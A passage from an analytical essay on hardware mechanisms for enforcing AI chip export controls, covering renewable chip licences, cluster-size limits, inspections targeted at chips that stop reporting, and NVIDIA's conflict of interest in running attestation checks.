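4. When the hours run out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

The nonce changes at every restart, so an owner can't reuse an old licence, and the chip only has to count hours while it is running. It therefore needs no clock that keeps time without power.

Caliptra or a similar root of trust could verify the firmware that enforces the licence, and the SVN could stop an owner from returning to a release without the licence check. However, the licence check and the part of the GPU that stops work would both be new, so chips already in use wouldn't have them. Their makers might be able to add a weaker version in firmware, but owners could decline the update.

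A smuggled chip with a 30-day licence could work for up to 30 days after the authority stopped renewing it. One-day licences would shorten that period to a day, but a licensing service outage of more than a day would then stop every chip that depended on the service. With either length, a server that restarted during an outage couldn't resume work.

Licences would let a regulator enforce reporting, which attestation alone cannot do, because a chip that never reported would eventually stop working. The owner would then have a strong reason to attack the licence check with fault injection, and one successful method might work on thousands of chips of the same model. Foreign governments would also have a much stronger case against licences than against location checks, because whoever controlled the licensing key could shut down data centres in another country. NVIDIA and Chinese authorities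 have both objected to this kind of kill switch.

### Limits on clusters and checks on training

Training the largest models takes many GPUs with fast connections between them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that hardware could verify how a cluster is connected and, if regulations authorised it, limit the number of AI chips in it. If the limit were 64, for example, an authority could sign a list of 64 chip keys, and each GPU would open a direct link only to chips on its list, after the two chips had authenticated each other over SPDM.

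However, GPUs can also exchange data through their servers' CPUs and network cards. Blocking this route entirely would prevent the GPUs from receiving work. A designer could limit its speed instead, but the limit would have to hamper large training runs without hampering honest customers. Training methods that need less communication would gradually make the limit less effective.

Verifying what a chip has trained is harder still, because evidence about firmware doesn't identify the workload. Attested firmware could keep signed records of each workload, but no current standard for component attestation defines such records. Someone would also have to check that the records matched the model the owner declared.

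International agreements don't necessarily require all of this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) made deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still found that countries could verify many agreements without speculative technology. Some could be verified with existing hardware, while others would need major investment in new verification equipment. This judgement covers verification as a whole, including inspections and other methods, so it doesn't mean that chips could verify an agreement by themselves, particularly if one country's government controls their manufacturer.

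### Chips that never report

A location check can't find a chip that doesn't respond. The chip could be broken, in storage, disconnected or in China. A smuggler can avoid the check by blocking the chip's connection to the verifier, and the chip will keep working.

A missing response is still useful if the regulator knows which chips should respond. Suppose 300 of 10,000 registered exported chips have stopped responding. Of these, 200 have failed or are in storage and 100 have gone to China. If inspectors asked to see ten of the 10,000 chips at random, they would have about a 10% chance of choosing at least one of the diverted ones. If they chose ten of the 300 unresponsive chips at random instead, the chance would be about 98%. This supports CSET's case for combining remote checks with physical inspections, because the remote checks narrow down which chips to inspect. The approach works only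 if diverted chips can't respond through a relay, so the remote checks have to be timed, and inspectors have to challenge the chips they are shown.

The regulator also needs a penalty for owners whose chips fail to report without explanation. It can't easily take away a working chip abroad, but it can refuse the owner's next shipment. That risk seems to matter to legitimate sellers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US reseller with a Malaysian hub, told CRN that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval. Refusing future shipments would not deter a company that needs only one. According to Erich Grunewald of IAPS, smugglers often use shell companies in third countries that disappear once the chips have gone to China.

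### Who runs the checks

With Fleet Intelligence, the operator chooses which servers run the agent and could modify it. A modified agent couldn't forge a Blackwell GPU's signature, but it could leave out some GPUs. It could also send false power and temperature readings, since NVIDIA describes signatures only for the attestation measurements. BIS would need its own list of the chips each operator has bought to notice omitted GPUs.

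NVIDIA has a conflict of interest because it certifies the chips and judges their evidence, but also earns money from the customers who would fail the check. This already matters in practice. Bloomberg has reported, according to Freedom Bunker, that NVIDIA's disclosures to the US government understated its Megaspeed sales by about 50,000 chips. The gap may have an innocent explanation, but a regulator that depends on the seller's records can't easily find out.

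BIS could depend less on NVIDIA without new hardware. It could generate the nonces itself, run its own landmarks, and receive each GPU's signed report instead of a pass-or-fail result. It would still need NVIDIA's certificates, reference values and revocation data, but NVIDIA could no longer drop a chip from the results unnoticed. The Chip Security Act allows such a system, but Commerce would decide whether to ask for one when it writes rules after the Act passes.
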